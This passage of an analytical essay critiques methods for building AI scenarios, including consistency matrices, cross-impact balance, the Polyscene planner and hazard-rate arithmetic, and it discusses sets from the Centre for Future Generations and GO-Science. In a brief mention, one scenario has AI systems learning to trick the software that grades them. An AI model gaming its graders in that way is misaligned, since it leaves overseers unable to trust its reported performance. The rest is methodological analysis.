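Kilian and colleagues planned to remove inconsistent pairs before this point, but their only example is a value paired with itself, and they don't list which other pairs they removed. They report a final total of 1,120 pairs. It is unclear how they got this number, since 46 values in 14 dimensions allow only 981 pairs.

They then used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts items with similar numbers into however many groups the user asks for. They chose four, and matched each value to the group in which it scored highest. The resulting scenarios were:

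- Balancing Act: countries turn inward, AI improves slowly, and advanced systems arrive after about 2062.
- Accelerating Change: a few technology companies gain power over governments, and AI changes society faster than institutions can manage.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks: advanced abilities emerge from many interacting AI systems, none of which is very capable alone.
- Emergence: an arms race leads to a fast takeoff outside the West before 2042.

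The four scenarios are useful as stories and cover a wide range. But most of the narrowing came from clustering, which grouped pairs by how likely and important they seemed, not by whether they could form a consistent world. The study therefore gives little reason to think these four are what remains of fifteen million configurations after the contradictions are removed. Its survey ratings are probably more useful than the scenarios.

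### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a set of AI scenarios in 2025 along with an unusually open account of how it made them. Its team first identified 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, such as where to invest or whether to sign a treaty. It then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and turned them into yes/no questions:

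- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks?
- Can AI speed up AI research and development at least threefold?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that is too advanced for humans to check?
- Is the leading US developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download the weights of a very powerful model?
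- Have the US and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed to restrict AI development?

Nine yes/no questions give 2^9 = 512 configurations. The team looked at pairs and triples of answers and struck out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published four exclusions:

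| Excluded combination | The centre's reason | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research is not automated, and alignment is unsolved | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | Irrelevance |
| One developer is far ahead, the US lead over China is narrow, and there is no international agreement | The first two can't both be true without coordinated development | Contradiction |
| Powerful models are open, and guardrails fail | Misuse is more relevant to policy | Irrelevance |
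| The US and China race, and AI research is not automated | Governments would not race without such rapid gains | Causal impossibility or low probability |

The question about AI agents appears in none of them, so both of its answers survive. Three of the four combinations of open models and guardrails remain, as do seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement. Automated research, alignment and the US–China race also have eight combinations, of which five remain. The total is

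2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210

so the exclusions remove 302 configurations, or 59%. Only the second exclusion resembles a contradiction, and on its own it removes just 64. Adding the claim about the race brings the number left down to 336. The other 126 went because the team considered them less relevant, not because they could not happen.

The team says it made the third exclusion to focus on futures in which people misuse open models. It should therefore have removed open models with *working* guardrails, but the published exclusion removes those with failing ones. This is probably a slip, since one of the final scenarios is about criminals misusing an open model. The count is 210 either way, but the surviving futures are different.

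The second exclusion makes sense only under one of the centre's two definitions of a narrow US lead. In the list of questions, a narrow lead is less than a year. An American company cannot be a year ahead of everyone while the United States is less than a year ahead of China, though an international consortium could be. But when the centre explains the exclusion, it describes the US lead as at least a year, which an American front-runner would easily satisfy. Judging answers only in pairs would also have missed this exclusion, because any two of the three answers are compatible.

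The first exclusion removes futures where AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved. Every remaining future with slower progress therefore has a solution to alignment, which seems unlikely. If alignment doesn't matter without automated AI research, it would be more natural to merge the solved and unsolved futures. The centre's own scenario about slow progress doesn't appear to follow the exclusion, since its AI systems keep learning to trick the software that grades them.

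The claim behind the fourth is also debatable, because governments can race to build a technology based on what they expect it to do. The United States began the Manhattan Project partly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, before anyone had shown that one would work.

These problems may not have affected the result much, because the exclusions cut the list by a factor of only 2.4, while the grouping that followed cut it by a factor of 21. The team sorted the roughly 210 remaining configurations into broad stories and asked whether changing one answer would make an important difference to each story. If not, it merged the variation into an existing story. This produced ten narratives, about as many as the team thought readers could handle.

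Twenty outside experts, none of them directly employed in the AI industry, then commented on drafts. The team had assumed, for example, that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the scenario now has both endings. The centre considered attaching probabilities but decided not to.

The published set, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. To help readers navigate them, it describes them along only two dimensions, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. This presentation is close to the two-axis method, although the scenarios came from listing combinations.

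The team made the largest cut before listing any combinations, by reducing the original 25 factors to nine. If each factor is a yes/no question, 25 factors give 33,554,432 combinations, which is 65,536 times as many as nine give. The team dropped some factors, such as a conflict over Taiwan or a shortage of training data, because they mainly influenced the core nine, and others, such as job losses, because they mainly followed from the nine.

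Several of the dropped factors later returned as events in the final scenarios. Plateau depends on a shortage of data, and one ending includes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. But because these factors had been dropped, nobody combined them systematically with the others. For example, no scenario has an invasion of Taiwan interrupting the Plateau world, although the published exclusions give no reason to leave it out.

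### Five scenarios for the British government

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines morphological analysis with the workshops described in the government's *Futures Toolkit*. GO-Science had to work quickly because it wanted the scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios and to a related paper on risks.

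The team started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and the geopolitical context. It gave each one two extreme outcomes, which makes 2^5 = 32 combinations. Checking each outcome against the others and removing the most implausible or incoherent combinations left 13. The experts then voted, and the team used the results to settle on five that were diverse and interesting enough. Only after this did the team put back the detail that it had removed by using extremes. The final scenarios have these scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

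| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Five scores from 1 to 5 allow 5^5 = 3,125 patterns, but the team never searched through them. It scored scenarios it had already chosen from the 32 combinations. Judging pairs did not save any work either, because there are 40 pairs to judge and only 32 combinations.

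The team left out new UK government policies so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario. It also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action and the scenarios assume there isn't any. GO-Science says such futures are still plausible. It separately sketches a positive future and suggests that governments work backwards from the future they want.

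This is a sensible design for testing policies, but it limits what else the set can be used for. All five scenarios are worrying because the team decided in advance that they would be, so they aren't evidence that AI will go badly. The set is also more useful for finding where a policy would help than for finding its downsides if it turned out to be unnecessary. AI Disappoints comes closest to testing for those downsides.

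No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, although half of the 32 original combinations had the more cooperative outcome. This may result from leaving out benign futures, or the experts may have found conflict more interesting. Officials who use only these five scenarios will not test a policy in a highly cooperative world.

### How much depends on the dimensions and the judges

The number of exclusions that planners make tells readers little about how much of the space has gone. The figures for the exercises above vary widely:

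| Exercise | Configurations | Pairs | Left after exclusions | Share left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GO-Science | 32 | 40 | 13 | 41% |
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 144 | 210 | 41% |
| Duczynski | 14,400 | 334 | 403 | 3% |
| Kempf, pairs only | 16,200 | 397 | 4,641 | 29% |
| Kilian and colleagues | 15,116,544 | 981 | Not stated | Not stated |

The two AI exercises with known results both kept 41% of their combinations, well above the 1% to 10% that Ritchey considers normal. This may be partly because they made relatively few exclusions, though each had a large effect. When every dimension has only two values, forbidding a single pair removes a quarter of the combinations. If GO-Science's experts had changed their minds about one pair, they could have restored or removed up to eight of the 32 combinations.

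The choice of dimensions also shapes the resulting scenarios. Three of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions are about relations between the United States, China and other countries, and two of its five scenarios are Arms Race and Diplomacy. GO-Science put all of geopolitics into one dimension and has no scenario centred on a race between the United States and China. It does have a dimension for how people and businesses use AI, and a scenario about disrupted work. The centre treated job losses as a consequence of other factors, so it covers work in an ending rather than a whole scenario. Both sets describe roughly the same period, and neither choice of dimensions is obviously wrong.

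Ritchey argues against seeking fully independent dimensions, at least for policy problems, because different groups describe the same problem in overlapping terms and the overlaps show where their positions conflict. Fully independent dimensions would also leave no incompatible pairs to remove, which would make the method pointless. But when dimensions overlap, planners can count one issue several times. Kilian and colleagues have separate dimensions for the dominant type of risk, the main technical risk and the available safety techniques, and some of their respondents objected that the categories were not all mutually exclusive.

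The results also depend on who judges the combinations. The Centre for Future Generations' own staff made the exclusions, and outside experts mostly reacted to draft stories. The experts could point out missing scenarios, and the centre hoped they would, but it is much easier to criticise a written story than to notice that one of the 302 scenarios the team had removed is missing. GO-Science involved experts earlier and let them vote. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, people with only basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while more experienced respondents stayed closer to the middle. The researchers attribute this to better judgement, but shared assumptions among people who work in the same field could also explain it.

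Ritchey advises keeping senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate, and flagging the decisions that only they can make. This reduces the influence of rank but does not address assumptions that the whole group shares. Two separate groups could judge the same pairs and compare their answers to detect those assumptions. With 40 or 144 pairs this would not take long, but neither GO-Science nor the Centre for Future Generations describes trying it.

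## Keeping only futures that causes can produce

A future can be free of contradictions even if nothing would cause or sustain it. The Centre for Future Generations had this kind of doubt about a US–China race without automated AI research. Cross-consistency assessment handles such doubts badly because planners cannot record that one value weakly discourages another, or that a third value would outweigh this effect.

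### Adding up the influences

Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968. Experts judged how the main variables in a system affect one another, and planners computed likely scenarios from a table of these judgements. Critics objected that expert opinion could not support such complicated calculations. In 2001, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed a simpler version, cross-impact balance, which needs only addition and comparison. He described it in full in 2006.

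Experts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders every value of the other dimensions, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a configuration, planners add up the scores that its values send to each dimension. For any value v of dimension j, the total is

T(j, v) = Σ S(zi → v), over every dimension i except j

Here zi is the configuration's value in dimension i, and S(zi → v) is the score from that value to v. The configuration survives if, in every dimension j, its own value zj does at least as well as every alternative v:

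T(j, zj) ≥ T(j, v)

Suppose that AI progress is fast or slow, governments race or have an agreement, and the rules for developers are light or strict. That makes eight configurations, none of them contradictory. In the invented scores below, each row shows how one value affects the values in the columns.

| | Fast | Slow | Race | Agreement | Light | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
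| Fast progress | | | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Slow progress | | | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Race | +2 | −2 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Agreement | −2 | +2 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Light rules | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Strict rules | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

One configuration combines fast progress, a race and strict rules. The race adds 2 to fast progress and the strict rules subtract 1, so fast progress has a total of +1 and slow progress has −1. The race also has the highest total in its dimension, with 2 − 1 = +1. But strict rules get +1 from fast progress, because it alarms people, and −2 from the race. Their total of −1 is lower than the +1 for light rules, so the configuration fails.

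The same sums for all eight give these totals. The two values in each dimension have opposite totals, so a negative total means that the other value has the higher one.

| Configuration | Progress | Governments | Rules | Survives? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, race, light | +3 | +3 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast, race, strict | +1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Fast, agreement, light | −1 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Fast, agreement, strict | −3 | −1 | +3 | No |
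| Slow, race, light | −3 | −1 | +3 | No |
| Slow, race, strict | −1 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Slow, agreement, light | +1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Slow, agreement, strict | +3 | +3 | +1 | Yes |

The first configuration survives even though fast progress favours strict rules, because the race outweighs that effect. Adding scores therefore handles combinations of three or more values, which planners can miss when they judge only pairs. But enough support from other values can outweigh a real contradiction, so planners still need to forbid contradictory pairs separately.

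Changing a single score can change which configurations survive. If the experts decided that slow progress favours light rules by 3 points instead of 1, because people would see little to regulate, the last configuration would fail and the one above it would survive. At 2 points the rules would tie, and both configurations would survive.

The choice of dimensions also affects which futures are ruled out. In this example, fast progress under an agreement with strict rules is ruled out because the agreement and the rules both slow progress. Strong commercial demand might keep progress fast anyway, but the example has no dimension for demand. Many people would like this future, and a planner should be reluctant to drop it based on only three dimensions.

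### From millions of configurations to a few

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, works through a slightly larger example. Five people can each agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion, which gives 3^5 = 243 configurations. The scores represent how the people influence each other. For instance, Tom thinks highly of Helen, while Ray tends to take the opposite side from Max. Only two configurations are consistent with the scores. In one, nobody has an opinion, so nobody pushes anyone else to take a side. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and everyone else disagrees. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. Such indirect effects are hard to spot by looking at one pair of people at a time.

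Real applications are much larger. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of the world in 2040 with 11 dimensions and 45 values. One dimension is global governance, for which the institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* lists four values, from minimal engagement to "thick" global governance. The values can be combined into 4.05 million configurations, and the institute reports that only a very small number of these are stable. A model of this size requires experts to provide about 1,800 scores, roughly twice the number of pairs of values from different dimensions, because they score each value's influence on the other separately.

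The method can also reveal gaps in a set of scenarios. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applied it to the emissions scenarios of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The four main storylines varied widely in how well their parts supported one another, and the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development. For climate planners, identifying a neglected bad outcome is arguably more useful than shortening the list.

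The scenario sets by GO-Science, the Centre for Future Generations, and Kilian and colleagues did not use cross-impact balance. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applied the method to Germany's energy transition, with one language model playing a panel of five specialists. The panel chose 15 dimensions with three values each, then agreed on a score and a confidence level for the influence of each value on every value of the other dimensions. That is 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, which would take a human workshop a long time.

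The simulated experts argued with one another, and the project's full transcripts exceed 250,000 words. The transcripts make the scores easier to check than those of most human panels, which rarely record dissent. But all five experts came from the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers.

### End states and paths

Given the scores, a configuration that passes the test would tend to persist, but passing does not show that the world could get there from the present. In the small example, a world that already has fast progress, a race and light rules would tend to stay that way. The other configuration that passes, with an agreement and slow progress, is just as stable, but something outside the model would have to bring it about.

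But a configuration that fails can still happen. Wars and financial panics don't last, so a method that keeps only settled states will tend to remove them, even though they often determine which settled state comes next.

Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure that is mainly a way to search for stable configurations. Planners start with any configuration, replace each value that loses in its dimension with the winner, and repeat until nothing changes. He gives four rules for which values to replace first. They all lead to the same survivors, but they can differ in the steps on the way and in whether the process settles at all. In the example above, replacing every losing value at once sends half of the eight configurations into an endless loop between "slow, race, strict" and "fast, agreement, light". Replacing only the weakest value each time avoids the loop. Because the steps depend on the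 rule, planners shouldn't read them as a history of how one state leads to another.

Some researchers have tried to add time. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) is one attempt, and Ross and Ross make another by linking a series of configurations at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, used the same energy data to measure how far each step was from a stable state. In runs with random shocks, including an especially strong one in 2030, an average of 43% of the periods ended in a configuration that would fail the usual test. This is partly an artefact of the model, which limits how many values can change in each period. But the real world may also still be adjusting to one change when the next arrives, especially if AI progress is fast.

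### Networks of scenarios

Scenario network mapping, a workshop method that Dennis List developed in 2005, makes the connections between scenarios the main product. About 20 people meet over several days and produce 30 to 50 short scenarios, compared with the usual two to eight. They draw these as a network, with an arrow from each scenario to any other it helps cause. Each scenario is also part of a larger one and consists of smaller ones. "Governments restrict AI", for instance, might contain separate scenarios for chip controls and licences.

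Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose using this method to map the routes to human-level AI. The 2009 workshop produced milestones, ranging from learning video games to doing ordinary human jobs, rather than a roadmap. Its organisers compared the problem to climbing a mountain with many routes, where nobody can tell which is easiest until they reach the top. A network works well here because its makers don't have to agree on a route. Someone who expects progress to come from imitating the brain and someone who expects it to come from larger language models can both add their paths, and the network shows where the paths meet.

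The paper proposes the exercise but does not carry it out. It acknowledges that planners normally use such methods for the forces around a technology, such as markets and the pace of research, and not for its technical parts. The number of possible links is also a difficulty, since forty scenarios allow 40 × 39 = 1,560 arrows and a group of 20 people will mostly draw the ones that occur to them. Such a map can also become outdated quickly. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that advances in games and language had cast doubt on more than half of the 2009 map within ten years.

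An arrow shows that one scenario helps to cause another, but not what else has to be true first, or who would act and why.

### Generating paths from rules

Automated planning, a branch of computer science, makes such conditions explicit. A planning program has a starting state and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. Normally the program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, has no goal and instead limits the number of events. It finds the different outcomes that the rules allow within that limit and returns one scenario for each.

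A simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise illustrates this. A war can break out, after which an oil-importing country can resupply its ally, and the oil cartel can respond with an embargo. The cartel can also split, which allows the importer's economy to grow. The preconditions permit 14 sequences of up to three events, including one in which nothing happens. Polyscene rejects ten of these because they contain a war or a split that leads to no further action. It rejects two more because the importer's ability to buy oil, which is what Shell cares about, ends where it began. Two sequences remain, one ending in an embargo and the other in growth.

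Polyscene also requires every action to further the actor's own objectives, respond to something another actor did to it, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. IBM's earlier Scenario Planning Advisor also used automated planning, but it favoured sequences that experts considered likely and then grouped similar ones. Polyscene does not rank its scenarios by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures over strange ones.

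The main test covers wars among six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) between 2021 and 2026. The program reached eight outcomes within five events. The rules contain 65 types of action. Each of the 15 pairs of countries starts as neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict, based mostly on the previous week's news. To start a war, a country has to mass forces and strike, and if the pair is not yet hostile, a threat has to come first. Three real wars appear among the eight outcomes: Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel and Iran–United States.

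### What a hit is worth

The eight outcomes also include two wars that did not happen, Iran–Ukraine and Russia–United States. A scenario is not a forecast, so neither these two wars nor the three hits are enough to judge the program. A program that put every pair at war in some scenario would never miss a war. The program can be wrong only in what it excludes, and it did well there, because none of the ten pairs it left at peace went to war.

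If someone had picked five of the 15 pairs at random, the chance of including all three wars would have been

(5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13) = 2.2%

This makes the result look impressive. However, seven pairs were already tense or hostile in the starting data, and these seven include all three wars. Removing two of the seven at random would have kept all three with a probability of

(5 × 4 × 3) / (7 × 6 × 5) = 29%

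Most of the success seems to come from noticing which countries were already on bad terms. The rules about causes added fairly little that this test can detect, and some of that may be because the designers knew what had happened.

The cut from 32,768 possible patterns of war and peace to eight is also less dramatic than it sounds, because all but 121 of the patterns contain at least three wars, which would take more than five events whatever the countries were like. The program also excludes complete peace, one of the 121, because it was the expected outcome and a scenario is supposed to be challenging. It kept eight of the remaining 120 patterns, which have one or two wars each.

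The outcomes did worse as complete descriptions of the world. Only one of the eight, a war between Russia and Ukraine alone, ever matched all 15 pairs at the same time. The war that began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was still going on at the end of the test, so Iran's later wars always overlapped with it. From 22 to 24 June 2025 all three wars were under way, and the program does not reach that pattern even with seven events.

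The paths were less accurate than the end states. In the scenario for a war between Iran and the United States, Iran attacks first, but in June 2025 the United States did. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support, but Iran supplied Russia with drones. Polyscene returns the first sequence it finds for each outcome, so each path is only one example of how the outcome could arise. Anyone using the paths to choose warning signs would need to see many more of them for each outcome.

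A second test looked at disruptions to four shipping routes over the same five years. Its rules had 17 types of action, and the outcomes depended on whether the route was closed at the end, whether container ships had diverted, and whether a manufacturer had stopped a production line for lack of parts.

| Route | What happened | What the program produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suez Canal | Ships avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 after attacks | The diversion, but after a blocked canal |
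| Suez Canal | Several European factories stopped production in January 2024 | Nothing |
| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024 and closed the port | The closure and the diversion |
| Panama Canal | Drought led Maersk to move some cargo by rail | A diversion, but by sea and after a blockage |
| Strait of Hormuz | None of the program's three outcomes by January 2026 | Three kinds of disruption |

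The program also produced the closure of the Suez Canal by the ship *Ever Given* in March 2021, but Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count this because they had used the event to set their thresholds.

The Suez result is weaker than it looks. Three yes/no questions give eight outcomes. The program excluded the one in which nothing goes wrong and the four in which a factory stops. It kept the other three, in which there is a closure, a diversion or both. As long as the factories kept running, any closure or diversion would therefore have matched an outcome it kept. Its only substantial prediction was that factories would not stop, but Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all halted plants in Europe.

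The stoppage was missed because the number of events was limited, not because the rules assume that factories never stop. Under the rules, a stoppage has to follow a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, and even seven events were too few. The outcomes that such a limit removes depend more on how detailed the rules are than on what could happen in the world. Planners should probably raise the limit until the list of outcomes stops growing, or describe the removed outcomes as unexplored. For the six countries, raising the limit from four events to seven increased the number of outcomes from five to eleven, so the list was still growing.

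### Judgements and fixed rules

Experts often cannot tell whether an influence deserves a score of 1 or 2, and a small change in scores can determine which futures remain. Ross tested this by drawing each score at random from a range around the experts' estimate, using a wider range where they were less confident. Out of 500 runs with uncertain scores and random shocks, 14 (2.8%) ended with high emissions. That outcome almost never appeared when the runs included shocks but kept the scores fixed at the experts' central estimates. A planner who used only the central estimates might have concluded that the causes could not produce high emissions and dropped that future.

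The 2.8% share depends on how fast Ross assumed uncertainty would grow, and it is not a probability. Ross doubled the uncertainty in the second period, tripled it in the third and so on, while Ross and Ross had increased it by only half by 2050. Ross describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating its paths as a validated model of how an economy adjusts.

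Varying the scores also leaves the list of factors unchanged. Ross suggests including a possible extra factor in some runs and omitting it in others, which would at least show whether it matters. Polyscene is similarly limited to the actions in its rules. Its rules for the Panama Canal contained no railway, so cargo could not have moved by rail, however many events there were.

This is a serious limitation for AI, because the actors and their abilities change quickly. A list of AI developers from 1 January 2021, the start date of the Polyscene tests, would have left out Anthropic, which was founded later that year. New abilities could also invalidate rules that seem safe today. In the six-country test, a country must mass forces before it can start a new war, which is reasonable for tanks and aircraft. But an attack by AI systems on another country's power grid might need no visible preparation,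 and a program with these rules would rule out such a war.

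## Narrowing futures over thousands of years

Extending a scenario from ten years to 10,000 adds an enormous number of possible histories, but it also gives every unstable arrangement more time to end. A balance of power between two AI developers could easily last until 2036, but expecting it to last until the year 12,000 requires a much better reason. Planners can therefore prune distant futures that depend on an unstable arrangement lasting, which they can rarely do over a decade.

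### How small yearly risks add up

The hazard rate is the probability per year that a state of affairs ends. If the hazard is a constant h, the probability that the state survives for T years is

P(T) = (1 − h)^T

Tegmark's example in *Life 3.0* is accidental nuclear war. If the chance of one is 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.0045%

so at least one such war is about 99.995% certain. Running the calculation backwards shows how stable a state has to be. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years,

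h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0069%

or about 1 in 14,400 a year.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 13% | 1 in 600 million | Effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 14,400 | 99.3% | 93% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Over ten years, even a 0.1% annual hazard leaves a 99% chance of survival, so a planner working on 2036 can ignore the difference between the last three rows. Over 10,000 years, that difference determines whether a state is likely enough to consider. Detailed scenarios are even less likely to last, because they usually require several conditions to persist. If ten independent conditions each have a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024.

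The formula gives the chance that something ends, but not what happens afterwards. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) thinks that even an all-out war between Russia and the United States would probably not cause extinction. If the survivors rebuilt their arsenals and the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, they could expect about ten such wars in 10,000 years. Tegmark's calculation is therefore evidence against 10,000 years without nuclear war, but not against human survival.

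Extinction is different because it is an absorbing state, which a world cannot leave once it enters, so its hazard is zero. If a world keeps some yearly chance of entering an absorbing state, and that chance does not shrink quickly, it will eventually enter one. Absorbing states and very stable ones are therefore the main candidates for the end of a long scenario. But the world in the year 12,000 might also be in a temporary state that began in 11,900. Hazard rates are evidence against today's arrangements lasting until then, but they don't rule out new short-lived ones.

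### Where the hazard rates come from

Tegmark's 0.1% is lower than his estimate in *Accidental Nuclear War* (Tegmark, 2009), where he put the chance of seeing a nuclear war between two superpowers in his lifetime at about 30%. If he meant another 40 years, that is roughly 0.9% a year. He based the estimate on a series of near misses, including one in January 1995, when Boris Yeltsin came within minutes of ordering a nuclear strike because of a Norwegian scientific rocket.

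Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years* quotes the physicist David Gross, who estimates a 2% chance of nuclear war each year and an expected wait of about 35 years. At that rate the average wait is actually 50 years, and 35 years is when the chance that a war has happened reaches 50%. Gross also says that people have a very small chance of living another 50 years, which is stronger than his estimate supports, since it leaves a 36% chance of no nuclear war in that time.

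These estimates rest on very little data. One could count the Cuban missile crisis as the only event of its kind since 1945, give it a one-in-three chance of having turned nuclear, and get a risk of about 1 in 240 a year. Someone else could reasonably give the crisis a one-in-ten chance instead. But the disagreement hardly matters over 10,000 years, because any constant annual risk from 0.1% to 2% makes a war almost certain.

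Natural extinction risks have a longer record. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* reports an estimate that they are below 1 in 14,000 a year, and likely below 1 in 87,000, because humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years. These bounds come from the formula for the chance of surviving that long, which would have been less than one in a million at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 and about 10% at 1 in 87,000. Even a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would mean an 11% chance of natural extinction over the next 10,000 years, so a long record doesn't rule out a noticeable risk.

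Survival so far is biased evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody is around to observe the cases in which everyone died. Tegmark and Bostrom make this point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* about events that would destroy the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole swallowing it. They avoid the bias by using the ages of planets. If such events were common, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that outside causes produce such catastrophes less than once in a billion years. That rate is negligible over 10,000 years, but the argument does not cover dangers that people create.

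### When the hazard changes

A constant hazard is convenient, and over thousands of years it is probably wrong. Suppose the hazard in year t is 1/(1,000 + t), so that it starts at about 0.1% and falls to 1 in 11,000 by the end of the period. The chance of surviving T years is then

P(T) = 1,000 / (1,000 + T)

which is 9% after 10,000 years, about 2,000 times the result for a constant 0.1%. The chance still approaches zero as T grows. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the state has an 82% chance of lasting forever. In general, a state can last forever only if its yearly hazards, added up over all future years, come to a finite total.

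Bostrom gives several reasons why the danger of extinction might fall over time. A civilisation that survives the creation of superintelligence could use it to plan, and one that spreads to several solar systems would be harder to destroy. Most of the dangerous technologies may also arrive within a few centuries, and any that were going to cause extinction would have done so by then. It is therefore risky to extend short-term estimates over thousands of years. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries. At a constant rate, this would imply a 99.9% chance of extinction within 10,000 years, which is far too pessimistic if the danger is concentrated in the next few centuries.

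Not knowing the hazard has a similar effect. Suppose planners think a state's hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or one in a million a year. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is then the average of 0.0045% and 99%, or about 50%. If they averaged the two hazards first, they would get a hazard of 0.05% and a survival chance of 0.7%. Planners who put a single best guess into the formula will therefore tend to prune too much.

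### Families of long futures

Bostrom divides the long-term future into four families, and he asks how each one fares as the horizon gets longer.

| Family | What happens | Effect of a longer horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and nothing replaces it | The cumulative probability only rises |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation keeps falling and recovering | Less and less likely |
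| Plateau | Technology levels off before it changes the human condition | Less likely, but more durable than recurrent collapse |
| Posthumanity | Technology radically changes the human condition | The cumulative probability of reaching it only rises, though civilisation could revert |

Recurrent collapse requires a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that learn from their predecessors, but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to a much higher level of technology, the pattern will eventually stop, unless that chance falls quickly enough from one cycle to the next. Historical collapses offer little evidence about this, because they were all local and other societies carried on.

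Anyone who predicts a plateau has to explain why technology would stop advancing. Bostrom considers three explanations: advanced technology is physically impossible, it is too difficult, or people decide against it. He sees no physical law that would block it. Difficulty would usually only delay it, because people can work through a long series of feasible steps given enough time. A decision to stop would have to hold in every country for tens of thousands of years. It would probably also require surveillance or mind control so powerful that life under it would no longer count as the human condition.

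These are strong arguments against a plateau that lasts indefinitely, but they are much weaker over a few centuries. Bostrom also accepts that a very stable political system with extensive surveillance could sustain a plateau for a long time. *1984*, one of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, describes such a world.

If recurrent collapse and plateaus are ruled out, two of the four families remain: extinction and posthumanity. This removes futures that resemble the present but leaves most others possible, because posthumanity includes almost everything that people disagree about. A peaceful society of uploaded minds and a cruel dictatorship over them would both belong to it.

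Seth Baum and colleagues (2019) use a different division. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* describes their four types:

- Status quo: civilisation stays about the same.
- Catastrophe: civilisation collapses.
- Technological transformation: radical technology fundamentally changes civilisation.
- Astronomical: civilisation expands into space.

Separating expansion from technological change is useful because a society could transform itself completely and stay on Earth. Bostrom's division works better for hazard rates, though, because a single catastrophe category combines permanent extinction with collapses that people recover from, and a longer horizon affects the two in opposite ways. A civilisation might also pass through several types, such as by transforming itself, settling other planets and then collapsing, so planners need to say whether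 they are classifying the path or its endpoint.

### Could AI make a society permanent?

"Lock-in" means that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. Such a state has a hazard close to zero, but it need not be an absorbing state, since something might still end it.

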